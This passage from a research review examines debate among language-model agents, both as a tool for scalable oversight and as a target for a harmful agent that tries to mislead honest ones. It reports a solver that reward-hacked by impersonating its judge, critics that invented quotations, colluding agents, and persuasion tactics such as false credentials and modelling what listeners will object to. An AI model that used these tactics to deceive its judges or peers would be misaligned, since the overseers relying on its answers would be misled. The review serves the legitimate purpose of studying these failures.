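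With a lone adviser, choosing the best of more drafts had the opposite effect. It improved the case for wrong answers more than the case for right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. Greater persuasive skill made the judge more accurate only when an equally skilled opponent argued the other side. Human judges' mistakes fit this explanation. When they chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was most often because the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by picking poor quotations.

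Khan and colleagues warn that their result depends on verified evidence. Without the quotation checker, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right. They also note that training has made chat models tend towards honesty, which may have weakened the dishonest side.

### Other tasks and trained debaters

A judge may also lack ability, and quotations cannot make up for that. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on 128 questions from each of nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and the judges were either the same model or weaker ones. Judges were more accurate with debate than with a lone adviser on every task, but the adviser was easy to beat because it had to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. *Human-LLM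 Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) includes the same caveat in its summary of this research.

Kenton and colleagues got less clear results when they compared debate with letting the judge answer alone. If the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. On written questions where everyone had the same information, debate helped GPT-3.5 and made no clear difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro, while Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than when they answered alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters it was judging. Most agents in a debating group are in a similar position to Gemini 1.5 Pro, since they read arguments by their equals about questions they have already answered.

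More persuasive debaters made judges only slightly more accurate, and mainly on the reading tasks. Selecting the best of four arguments seemed to make a debater more persuasive without making verdicts noticeably more accurate. The truthful side had an advantage throughout. Khan and colleagues found that this advantage grew with the debaters' skill, but here it did not clearly do so on questions without a hidden text.

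Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases in which the stronger model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges were much more likely to notice that this answer was wrong if an opponent argued against it than if the model advised them alone, but the opponent made them slightly less accurate when the answer was right. Because the stronger model chose the right answer on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, adding an opponent did not make judges more accurate overall. On the reading tasks, judges did better with the lone adviser. On the other tasks, weaker judges also did better with the adviser, while the strongest judge did about equally well either way.

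Neither study trained its debaters to win. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to do so, using stories like those in the study by Khan and colleagues. The model debated copies of itself, and a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts judged the debates. The researchers then used preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies. Each pair contained two speeches for the same side, and the better speech was the one that left the judge more confident in that side.

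Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points in a test on 433 questions. Training a lone adviser to persuade the same judge made the adviser more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate. After training, the debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story. The trained adviser seemed to quote less, and almost all the quotations in its second speech repeated those in its first.

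Arnesen and colleagues also tested whether refutation explains the benefit of debate. They showed the judge speeches from two advisers side by side, one arguing for each answer, neither of whom had seen the other's speeches. The judge was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for a real debate and 68% for a single adviser. Most of the benefit therefore came from reading a case for both answers, and very little from the debaters' replies to each other. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant change when they cut debates from three turns to one. These results support the idea that true answers have better evidence behind them, but give little support to the original claim about refuting lies.

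### Stronger models in 2026

The models in those studies are now more than two years old. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran similar tests with newer models on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic commented on it, and a weaker judge that could see the whole problem decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, a lone adviser argued for a solution it had produced itself, rather than one chosen for it.

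The next table gives gains in points of macro-F1, which is high only if the judge recognizes both right and wrong solutions. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem rather than just summarizing what the speakers said.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, lone adviser | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
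| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | Code | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss 120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two pairs showed no gain that the researchers could distinguish from chance. In both, the critic was at best slightly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked less once it could read a critic's opinion. The researchers later added mathematics problems, on which the gpt-oss pair did gain from debate but the weaker Qwen pair still did not. With so few pairs, it is hard to separate the effects of these two conditions from the effect of the models' general ability.

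In these debates, the critic could agree with the proposed solution, and nobody had to defend an answer they thought was wrong. The study therefore shows that an honest second opinion can help a weaker judge, but it does not test whether the judge could resist a debater who was trying to deceive it.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained models against each other. One copy of a Gemini model solved mathematics problems, another copy argued that the solutions were wrong, and a weaker judge awarded the points. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that impersonated it. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for longer, and the solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. Some solvers were also told to give wrong answers, but they learned to ignore the instruction,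 probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win points. A harmful agent in a debating group has no such incentive to abandon its wrong answer.

The same experiments show that the truthful side can easily lose its advantage. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing long objections, because the judge favoured length. When the experimenters gave the judge less room to reason, the critic invented quotations and made other false accusations, and the judge often believed them. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will learn to fool the judge unless the rules restrict them. When they trained a critic to convince the judge of the true verdict, whichever side that verdict favoured, the critic improved only slowly.

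### Why both findings can be true

A judged debate tests whether a judge can pick out the right answer when someone argues for each side, while an attack on a debating group tests whether agents who may already have the right answer will keep it.

| | Judged debate | Group with a harmful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Case for the right answer | One debater must defend it throughout | Honest agents may drop it at any time |
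| Skill of the two sides | Usually two copies of one model | Equal in the plain attack, unequal if only the harmful agent gets extra help |
| Decision | A judge who argues for neither side | Usually a majority vote of the debaters |

In an ordinary multi-agent debate, no agent is assigned to defend the right answer. If the honest agents abandon it, the harmful agent's position becomes similar to that of a lone adviser, who succeeds more often with greater persuasive skill, whether or not the advice is true.

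The group also has no separate judge. Each honest agent argues, judges and votes, so when one switches to the wrong answer, the right answer loses a vote, and in the next round the remaining honest agents read one more message for the wrong answer and one fewer for the right one. A separate judge's mistake does not stop the debater who is right from arguing. A judge also does not need to agree with the debaters, while a group that is supposed to settle on a joint answer may put pressure on its members to agree.

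Equal skill is the one condition that an ordinary group can meet. When every agent is a copy of the same model with the same resources, the harmful agent has no advantage in ability. It gains one if it alone receives documents, runs on a larger model or selects its best arguments. Suppose that arguing for the truth gives a debater a 100-point Elo lead over an equally skilled opponent, so that it wins 64% of the time. If both sides become 200 points more persuasive, the lead stays the same, but if only the liar does, the truthful side trails by 100 points and wins 36% of the time. Khan and colleagues improved both sides together, so their results do not show that the truthful side would keep its advantage if only the liar improved.

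The starting accuracies also differ. Their model judge improved from 48% to 76%, which is a success even though the wrong answer still won about a quarter of the debates. If an honest agent could answer 90% of the questions correctly alone, a fall to 76% after the discussion would be serious harm. Debate is most useful to a judge who lacks information and most dangerous to agents who already know the answer but can be talked out of it.

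A separate judge does not by itself make a group safe. Liu and colleagues tested groups that had a judge but no agent instructed to defend the truth. When three of the five GPT-4o agents in a group colluded, they changed more than a quarter of the right answers to wrong ones.

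## The view that agents give way to agreement, not to arguments

Honest agents can lead one another into error even without a harmful agent. On the third view, this happens because language models are swayed much more by the answers other agents give than by the reasons for them. A harmful agent would then only have to keep giving a wrong answer until an honest agent repeats it, and each repetition would make the next more likely. The harm would depend heavily on how many agents share the answer, and little on the harmful agent's knowledge, model size or arguments.

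### A model in which agents only count answers

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) expresses this view mathematically. It represents an agent's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The agent picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself, regardless of the reasons they gave.

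Suppose that the right answer has weight a out of a total weight A, so the agent's chance of answering correctly is p = a/A. It then reads n answers, of which c are right. Its new chance is

(a + c) / (A + n)

If all the agents are identical, c averages np, so the average new chance is still p. For example, if three agents each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on the wrong one, p is 60%. On average, 1.8 of their three answers are right, and (6 + 1.8)/(10 + 3) is still 60%. In a single debate, the belief rises to 69% if all three agents answer correctly and falls to 46% if all three answer wrongly, but the gains and losses cancel on average.

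Mathematicians call such a process a martingale, because the expected next value always equals the present one, as with a gambler's money in a fair game. Debate in this model cannot raise an agent's expected correctness. Voting still helps, since the majority of three independent agents with p = 60% is right 64.8% of the time. If they exchange answers once before voting, this falls to 64.6%, because a lucky or unlucky set of answers now shifts all three beliefs together.

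The result depends on each agent's belief matching the average belief of the agents it reads, itself included. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition, but agents arranged in a line or a ring may not. The model also assumes that every answer has the same influence, whether the argument for it is good or bad. It can therefore show what debate would achieve if agents ignored arguments, but it cannot show that they do.

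Later theory has mostly relaxed that assumption. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* adds confidence scores, and expected correctness rises if agents tend to be more confident when they are right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gets a similar rise when each agent also forms a private critique of the debate, provided the critiques favour the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites the neutral result alongside a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate beats a majority vote under other conditions.

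Choi and colleagues do not model a harmful agent, but adding one is simple. If one of the three agents in the example always gives the wrong answer, without giving any reasons, the expected number of right answers in the first round drops from 1.8 to 1.2. The honest agents' chance of being right falls from 60% to 55.4% after one exchange, 51.9% after two and 49.2% after three.

### Votes with and without a debate

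To test the idea, Choi and colleagues gave groups of five agents seven sets of questions. Averaged over the sets, a plain vote among copies of Qwen 2.5 7B was right 76.9% of the time, compared with 73.8% for the best of nine versions of debate and 72.1% for a single agent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.4%, 69.9% and 62.0%. Qwen's gap came entirely from the two mathematical sets. On the other five, the best version of debate matched or slightly beat the vote.

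They also found that whether debate or voting scores higher can depend on how a program extracts the final answers. With the extraction method of Du and colleagues, debate scored 75.3% on grade-school mathematics and voting scored 67.0%. When agents had to write their answers in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%. Part of the advantage that early studies reported for debate may have come from misread answers.

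If debate is neutral, the average accuracy of individual agents should stay level from round to round. Over five rounds, Qwen's accuracy stayed at about 80% on medical questions but fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. Choi and colleagues describe the results as essentially flat, though a nine-point drop looks more like a drift towards error. Other models drift towards correct answers. *When Debate Helps* (2026), for example, reports a persistent gain over voting for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The assumption that debate is neutral is useful mainly as a baseline for measuring such departures.

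### Asking again without any messages

An agent may change its answer only because it is asked to reconsider. Researchers measure how often this happens with a control in which agents get the same request to revise but see no messages from other agents.

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five copies of GPT-4o on 1,040 MMLU-Pro questions on which the copies disagreed. The agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, 47% when they saw the others' answers without reasons, and 51% when they also saw the full reasoning. More than half of the answers that changed after the agents saw bare answers had also changed when the agents reconsidered alone. Many of the changes in a debate transcript may therefore have happened without any influence from the other agents.

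When the agents saw only one another's answers, without any arguments, they switched to another agent's answer in 29.3% of the cases where their answer had stayed the same in the control. This is a fairly pure form of conformity. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Over all 4,900 questions in the study, the majority was right 77.35% of the time both after full debate and after the agents had reconsidered alone.

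Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, used groups of ten identical agents and added a second control, in which each agent read other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems. This control shows the effect of extra text alone. The next table gives the group's accuracy after three rounds. GSM-Hard consists of grade-school problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard covers five difficult MMLU subjects. The last column shows how often an agent with a right answer gave it up after reading the others.

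| Model and questions | Revising alone | Unrelated reasoning | Debate | Right answers abandoned in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM-Hard | 61.0% | 63.2% | 58.8% | 6.9% |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM-Hard | 48.3% | 31.3% | 20.7% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 41.0% | 40.3% | 39.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU-Hard | 66.7% | 65.0% | 60.7% | 12.9% |
| Ministral 3 8B, MMLU-Hard | 65.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% | 14.8% |
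| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Hard | 47.7% | 43.7% | 45.0% | 21.4% |

Debate never beat revising alone, although for Llama the differences could have been due to chance. Debate also required the models to process two to three times as much text.

Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of the loss to conformity. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen's agents gave the previous round's most common answer 85.5% of the time. That figure probably includes agents that already held this answer, so it overstates how many switched to it. Better evidence of conformity is that an average of 90.1% of Qwen's agents shared an answer after debate, compared with 81.7% after revising alone.

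Their most striking result does not fit the explanation. Ministral's agents abandoned 70% of their right answers on GSM-Hard, but agreement in the group fell from 55.2% to 42.3%, so they were not converging on a shared answer. Reading other agents' calculations seems to have disrupted their own, and unrelated calculations also did considerable damage. A harmful agent could exploit this weakness too, just by adding confusing text.

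### Answers fixed before the reasoning

*Who Convinced Whom?*, a study from October 2026, uses the control without messages to examine when an agent settles on its answer. The researchers call this control "reflection" and run it for as many rounds as the debate. Each debate involves three copies of one small open model (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B). The 2,400 questions cover knowledge, moral judgement and safety.

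The researchers selected the turns in which an agent changed its answer. They went back to the point where the agent had read the messages but had written nothing, and made it answer immediately. If this answer matched the one it later gave, they counted the change as already determined at that point.

| Model | Already fixed, debate | Already fixed, reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
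| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

Qwen agents had therefore made about two-thirds of their changes in debate before they began to explain them, so the explanations often justified decisions already reached. This is a reason to distrust agent 2's account of its switch in the buffer-overflow debate.

Two further tests on Qwen checked the method. Inserting neutral filler before the forced answer left the gap between debate and reflection almost unchanged, but inserting reasoning about a different question shrank it from 43 points to under 5. Most of that change came from reflection, where the share of fixed answers rose from 22.3% to 48.0%. The forced answer evidently depends in part on the text just before it, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution.

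An agent that decides early may also have been persuaded by an argument rather than by the other agents' agreement. It had already read their complete arguments when the researchers forced it to answer. A good argument could have convinced it as it read, just as a person can accept a proof before being able to repeat it.

### Three agents, about one opinion

The group results fit the view better. Three rounds of debate raised accuracy by 1.2 points for both Qwen and Gemma, compared with a vote on the first answers. Llama gained half a point, which could have been chance. But all three agents in a group agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after reflection, by 3.1 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama. Llama's debating groups were unanimously wrong on 19.2% of questions.

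To measure how much independence remains, the researchers calculate an effective number of voters:

3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness. The three agents count as three voters if they make mistakes independently (ρ = 0) and as one if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). After twelve rounds on questions they initially disagreed on, the debating agents counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that had only reflected. A vote among the debating agents was therefore hardly more informative than asking one of them.

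Agents can lose independence without harm, since three agents that have all found the right answer also count as one voter. But debate tended to confirm the answer that led at the start. Groups that began split two to one and ended unanimous settled on the majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. For Qwen and Gemma, this share was about the same whether the final answer was right or wrong. When the first majority was wrong, debates between Qwen or Llama agents ended with all three endorsing that wrong answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama without messages.

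When the two honest agents agree, a single harmful agent starts out in the minority, and a tendency to side with the majority protects the group. The same tendency helps the harmful agent once an honest agent joins it, or if an honest agent makes the same mistake on its own.

### Where arguments still count

*Who Convinced Whom?* also contains the best evidence against the view. The researchers split each peer's message into its final answer and its reasoning, and measured how far each part moved the reader towards the peer's answer. For Qwen, the answer alone multiplied the odds of adopting the peer's choice by 1.8, and the reasoning alone by 3.7. In logits (the natural logarithm of the odds), these effects are 0.59 and 1.31, so reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined effect. In Gemma, it accounted for 60%. The study gives figures for all three models only on moral questions, where reasoning's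 share was between 66% and 70%.

An agent that only counted answers would not respond this way. Still, the comparison does not isolate the quality of the argument. The researchers removed the line with the final answer, but reasoning usually reveals which answer it supports, so some of its effect may come from the answer. Longer text may also be more persuasive regardless of its content.

Ordinary agents also give extra weight to their own previous answers. When the researchers relabelled a peer's response as an agent's own earlier answer, without changing the wording, the agent moved towards it by 0.75 to 1.30 logits. This bias works against conformity and explains why some proposed defences hide which agent wrote each response.

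Agents can also express agreement without changing their answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, put 50 questions about political and social issues to groups of two or three newer models, including versions of GPT-5.6. Agents were told to seek common ground on some turns and to challenge the previous speaker on others. They reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when told to seek common ground, compared with 10% to 19% when told to challenge. Yet in 92% to 97% of comparisons, an agent's last answer was the same as its first.

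As a control, Qian replaced a peer's argument with filler of the same length. When two successive replies both leaned towards disagreement, members endorsed their own earlier statement less strongly after reading a real argument than after reading filler. The effect was larger for Qwen3.8-27B, which usually moved only from complete to near-complete agreement with its earlier statement and almost never gave up its answer. These models were neither very conformist nor easy to persuade. However, the questions had no right answer, and a model that keeps its political opinion may still give way on a medical question it is unsure about.

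### Telling conformity from persuasion

The attack by Amayuelas and colleagues always paired a wrong answer with an argument for it, so their results do not separate the effects of the two. Following the majority cannot explain GPT-3.5's losses in the first exchange, but counting answers, as in the model of Choi and colleagues, might. If an agent gave its own starting belief only as much weight as one message, its accuracy would fall from 55.5% to 41.6%, almost exactly the 41.4% that Amayuelas and colleagues measured. The model fits the next exchange less well. The agent's accuracy would fall only to 35.7%, because its accumulated weights make its belief harder to change, while the accuracy of GPT-3.5's agents fell to 28.3%.

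Separating the two explanations requires changing the argument while keeping the answer and the number of agents supporting it the same. Hao and colleagues came close by testing models with a single peer, keeping its wrong answer fixed and varying what came with it. The table shows how often each model adopted that answer.

| The peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
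| Wrong answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Answer and generic text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Answer and a plausible false argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

GPT-4o adopted the bare answer in most cases, so conformity could account for most of its errors. It gave way more often to text that merely resembled reasoning than to the bare answer, whereas such text made DeepSeek less likely to yield. A specific false argument was the most effective message for all three models, and with DeepSeek and Qwen it succeeded about twice as often as the bare answer. The rates are too high to generalize from because Hao and colleagues chose cases in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. The messages also differed in length.

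The number of peers who answered correctly had a strong effect of its own. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues constructed the answers of four peers and varied how many were right. GPT-4o's accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

A debate with a harmful agent would need the same kind of comparison. The honest agents could face the same question four times: with no messages, with the harmful agent's bare answer, with that answer and irrelevant text of equal length, and with its full argument. The other honest agents' messages would have to be identical wherever they appeared. Only the first exchange would count, because later ones would combine the effect of the argument with that of the support it had already won. If the bare answer did nearly as much damage as the full argument, the harmful agent would be exploiting conformity.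 If most of the damage appeared only with the full argument, the agent would be persuading the others, and a more skilful argument could be expected to do more harm. In a second test, one, two or three agents would give the same argument word for word. Any further switches would come from the number of agents alone, because the repetitions would add no new reasons.

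## Does superior knowledge help the harmful agent?

In tests by Hao and colleagues, a plausible false argument swayed all three models more than a bare wrong answer did. A harmful agent that knows more might therefore be more persuasive, though its knowledge would make no difference if honest agents only counted answers.

In the buffer-overflow debate, a harmful agent that knew A was right could avoid giving that answer by accident and prepare for the arguments for A. If it had a programming manual, it could use true details from it to argue for B. If it knew the other agents' doubts, it could concentrate on them. And if the program introduced it as a security engineer, the others might believe it even if it knew no more than they did.

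### Knowing the right answer

Amayuelas and colleagues never told their harmful agent that the answer it had to defend was wrong. The agent may have found that answer plausible unless it knew the right one, in which case it had to argue against the answer it would otherwise have given.

The little evidence available suggests that knowing the truth does not help an agent choose a tempting wrong answer, although one would expect it to. Liu and colleagues' harmful agent did less damage when it chose its own wrong answer, though the difference was only a few questions.

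In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether models argue worse against their own beliefs. They counted an answer as a belief if the model gave it consistently, even when the question was reworded. They put 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. The models then debated in pairs before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, taking three turns each. In one version, each debater argued both sides of every question.

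All four models had higher Elo ratings when they defended what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared a model's arguments for each side, it more often preferred those that contradicted the model's belief, rating them clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they doubt how far the comparison holds for AI.

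The judge's own opinion may explain the ratings more simply. Across repeated debates on the same question, Haiku chose the same side about 85% of the time, whichever model argued for it. Many of the questions were also hardly contentious, such as whether you should joke about a shopper's height when they cannot reach the top shelf. If the debaters and the judge all start with the same opinion, the debater defending it will usually win, even if believing it does not improve the argument. Having each model argue both sides makes the comparison between models fair, but it does not remove this advantage. A better test would use questions on which two debaters disagree, and compare how well the same side does when argued by the debater who believes it and by the one who does not.

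The questions were also subjective, so the study cannot show what happens when a model knows that a factual claim is false. It gives weak evidence that knowing the truth puts a harmful agent at a disadvantage in arguing, and no evidence that it helps.

An agent can also be influential without being right. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* describes three models debating diagnoses of plants from photographs. Grok-4.20-Fast was among the least accurate and changed its own verdict in only 1.3% of cases, but the other two models cited its reasoning for 446 of their changes. These counts rely on the models' own explanations, which may not give the real cause. They also do not show how often each model disagreed with the others and so had a chance to persuade them.

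### Holding more material on the subject

Documents can give a harmful agent true details to use in a false argument, but they may also contain evidence against that argument. When Amayuelas and colleagues gave their harmful agent extra text from web pages, agreement with the agent rose for GPT-4o but not for GPT-3.5. The pages probably supported the right answer more often than the wrong one, so the agent may have had to argue against its own sources.

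*When collaboration fails* (Insaf Kraidia and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*) makes a stronger claim for retrieval. Its abstract reports that retrieval and best-of-N can both strengthen an attack by making flawed arguments seem more credible, and that retrieval can do so even when the retrieved text is poor. It also reports that one harmful agent can lower a group's accuracy by 10–40% and raise consensus on wrong answers by more than 30%.

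Most of this closely resembles the 2024 study by Amayuelas and colleagues, which reported almost the same range for the fall in accuracy and also tried best-of-N, added text, more agents, more rounds and a defence in the prompt. The two papers are too similar to count safely as independent measurements. The claim about poor retrieval is new, and it goes further than the mixed results of 2024.

If poor text really helps the harmful agent, the agent is not gaining much knowledge of the subject, and may only be gaining names, dates and quotations that make it look informed. The generic text in Hao and colleagues' tests may have swayed GPT-4o in the same way, though it had the opposite effect on DeepSeek.

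Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, studied what happens when a document contradicts what a model remembers. They took passages that answered factual questions and altered the answer in some of them, for example by dating an Iranian census to 1966 or 2106 instead of 2006. In an ordinary judged debate, one debater started from the passage's answer and the other from the answer the model gave without seeing the passage. The table shows how often the final answer was right.

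| Model | Genuine passage, 1 round | Genuine passage, 5 rounds | Altered passage, 1 round | Altered passage, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.7% | 90.3% | 24.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 96.0% | 57.3% | 45.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 55.7% | 97.0% | 26.3% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 61.7% | 99.3% | 50.3% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.7% | 93.3% | 35.7% | 25.7% |

Longer debates made all five models more likely to agree with the passage, whether it was true or false. Accuracy rose much more on genuine passages than it fell on altered ones, but a harmful agent would benefit only from the fall. Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost half of its right answers on the altered passages between the first round and the fifth.

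Zhou and colleagues then hid the passage from the debater who argued against it, which comes close to giving a harmful agent private documents. With this method, GPT-4o was right on 54.5% of the altered passages, compared with 42.3% when it read the passage and answered without a debate. An opponent without the document could therefore still be useful, but the improvement may not come from the debate, because the method also uses the model's confidence in its original answer and lets it decline to answer.

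The debater with the passage also differed from most harmful agents because its document stated the wrong answer outright. A harmful agent with genuine documents would have to support a false conclusion with true statements.

### Knowing how listeners react

An agent can tailor its argument if it knows what its listeners will object to. *ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2025) gave this knowledge to small persuader models with 3 billion parameters. Before each turn, the persuader lists likely objections to its claim. A separate program then uses the conversation to predict how strongly the listener agrees with each objection, and the persuader receives these predictions along with its instructions.

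The researchers trained persuaders with and without this help, rewarding them when a listener moved towards the claim. They measured the listener's opinion by asking it to rate both the claim and its opposite from 0 to 4:

Agreement = 0.5 + (rating of claim − rating of opposite) / 8

A listener that gives the claim a rating of 1 and its opposite a rating of 3 has an agreement score of 25%. If both ratings change to 2, the score rises to 50%, a shift of 25 points. The next table shows the average shift after each side has taken three turns, for two persuaders and three listeners. Both persuaders trained against Qwen 2.5 7B, so the other two listeners were new to them.

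| Persuader | Listener | Training alone | Training and predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.7 | 19.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | 12.9 | 11.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Phi-4 | 16.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.0 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.7 | 18.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-4 | 28.6 | 30.4 |

The predictions added nearly 3 points on average, less than a quarter of the 12.5 points that one step in one rating is worth. The benefit was nearly 5 points with the listener from training, and for one persuader it disappeared with an unfamiliar listener. This suggests that the knowledge is partly specific to one model. A harmful agent among copies of itself might therefore have an advantage, since its own reactions would be a good guide to theirs.

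These listeners were told to oppose the claim at first, and the claims were controversial opinions rather than factual errors. A listener that becomes slightly more sympathetic to a policy may still keep a correct calculation. The experiment shows that information about the listener can improve persuasion, but not that it helps an agent persuade a listener to replace a correct answer with a false one.

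Carro and colleagues also found that models often defend the side a judge seems to favour, even when they believe the other. Before some debates, they described a judge likely to disagree with the model's belief and asked the model which side it wanted to defend. The judge actually had instructions to remain objective, so the experiment could not show whether matching an audience's opinions helps a debater persuade it.

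### Appearing to know

Listeners that cannot check a claim may rely on signs that its author is competent. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, researchers gave an agent its own earlier argument for one answer and a peer's argument for another. They described the peer as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. They measured how the description changed the odds that the agent would choose the peer's answer over its own.

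| Model | Professor instead of ordinary person | Strong record instead of poor | Professor with a poor record, compared with no description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | × 1.08 | × 1.75 | × 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | × 1.01 | × 2.40 | × 0.37 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | × 2.21 | × 6.72 | × 0.38 |

Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of choosing a peer's answer over its own when the peer is described as having a poor record. If the peer is instead described as having a strong record, that chance rises to about 30% for Qwen, 38% for Llama and 63% for Gemma, so only Gemma would then prefer the peer's answer. These figures measure changes in preference, not how many answers changed.

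Track record had a larger effect than status in every model, but the comparison is uneven because a poor record is a warning in a way that being an ordinary member of the public is not. The more relevant comparison for a harmful agent is between a strong record and no description at all. Calculations from the study's figures suggest that a strong record multiplied the odds by about 1.4 for Qwen, at most 1.3 for Llama and nearly 3 for Gemma. Much of the effect of track record therefore came from distrust of peers with poor records.

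Other experiments found that titles matter more. In *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), models answered questions in mathematics, law and medicine after seeing someone endorse an answer. In medicine, the endorsers ranged from students to board-certified physicians. When the endorsed answer was wrong, accuracy fell by about 2 points if the endorser had the lowest level of expertise and 36 points if the endorser had the highest. The models also became more confident in their mistakes. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) also reports that authority labels made models more likely to choose the endorsed answer, right or wrong. One possible reason for the difference is that a title matters most when a model has no better evidence of reliability. The choice of models may also matter, since the effect of status in *Who Convinced Whom?* varied seventyfold between Llama and Gemma.

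A credential can also make agents that lack one less persuasive. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that models followed a wrong majority 13.3% of the time when nothing identified the majority's members, and 23.5% of the time when those members had a safety credential. When one peer without the credential gave the right answer, the rate rose to 35.8%. An honest agent that defends the right answer might make others more likely to follow the harmful side if that side seems better qualified.

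An agent may seem knowledgeable without any label. In one example from *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, a model sided with one larger adversary against four correct peers, apparently because the adversary's argument was more sophisticated. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), where two models debated questions about cause and effect, each was more likely to change its answer when its opponent reported higher confidence. The researchers could not tell whether the number itself was persuasive or whether confident opponents argued better. But debate still corrected 577 wrong answers that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence.

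The harmful agent in the 2024 study had no title or track record. A system that assigns expert roles or displays past accuracy would give such an agent more to exploit. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* recommends basing an agent's influence on its measured reliability rather than on labels. This would stop an agent from gaining influence by inventing a title, but a harmful agent could still answer ordinary questions correctly and then lie on an important one.

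### What the honest agents already know

The best-supported advantage is appearing knowledgeable. When experimenters changed a source's title, credentials or track record, models moved towards the answers of whichever source was described as better, even when those answers were wrong. Some evidence suggests that information about listeners helps an agent persuade them, but only on matters of opinion. The evidence on whether extra documents help is mixed, and knowing the right answer has not been shown to make a false argument more persuasive.

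Honest agents' knowledge can offset at least some of these advantages. Zhou and colleagues asked models each question 32 times without a passage to see how reliably they knew the answer. When a model was right at least 85% of the time, making the false answer less plausible quickly stopped it from accepting the altered passage. When it was right less than 30% of the time, it followed the passage in more than 70% of cases, even when the false answer was wildly implausible.

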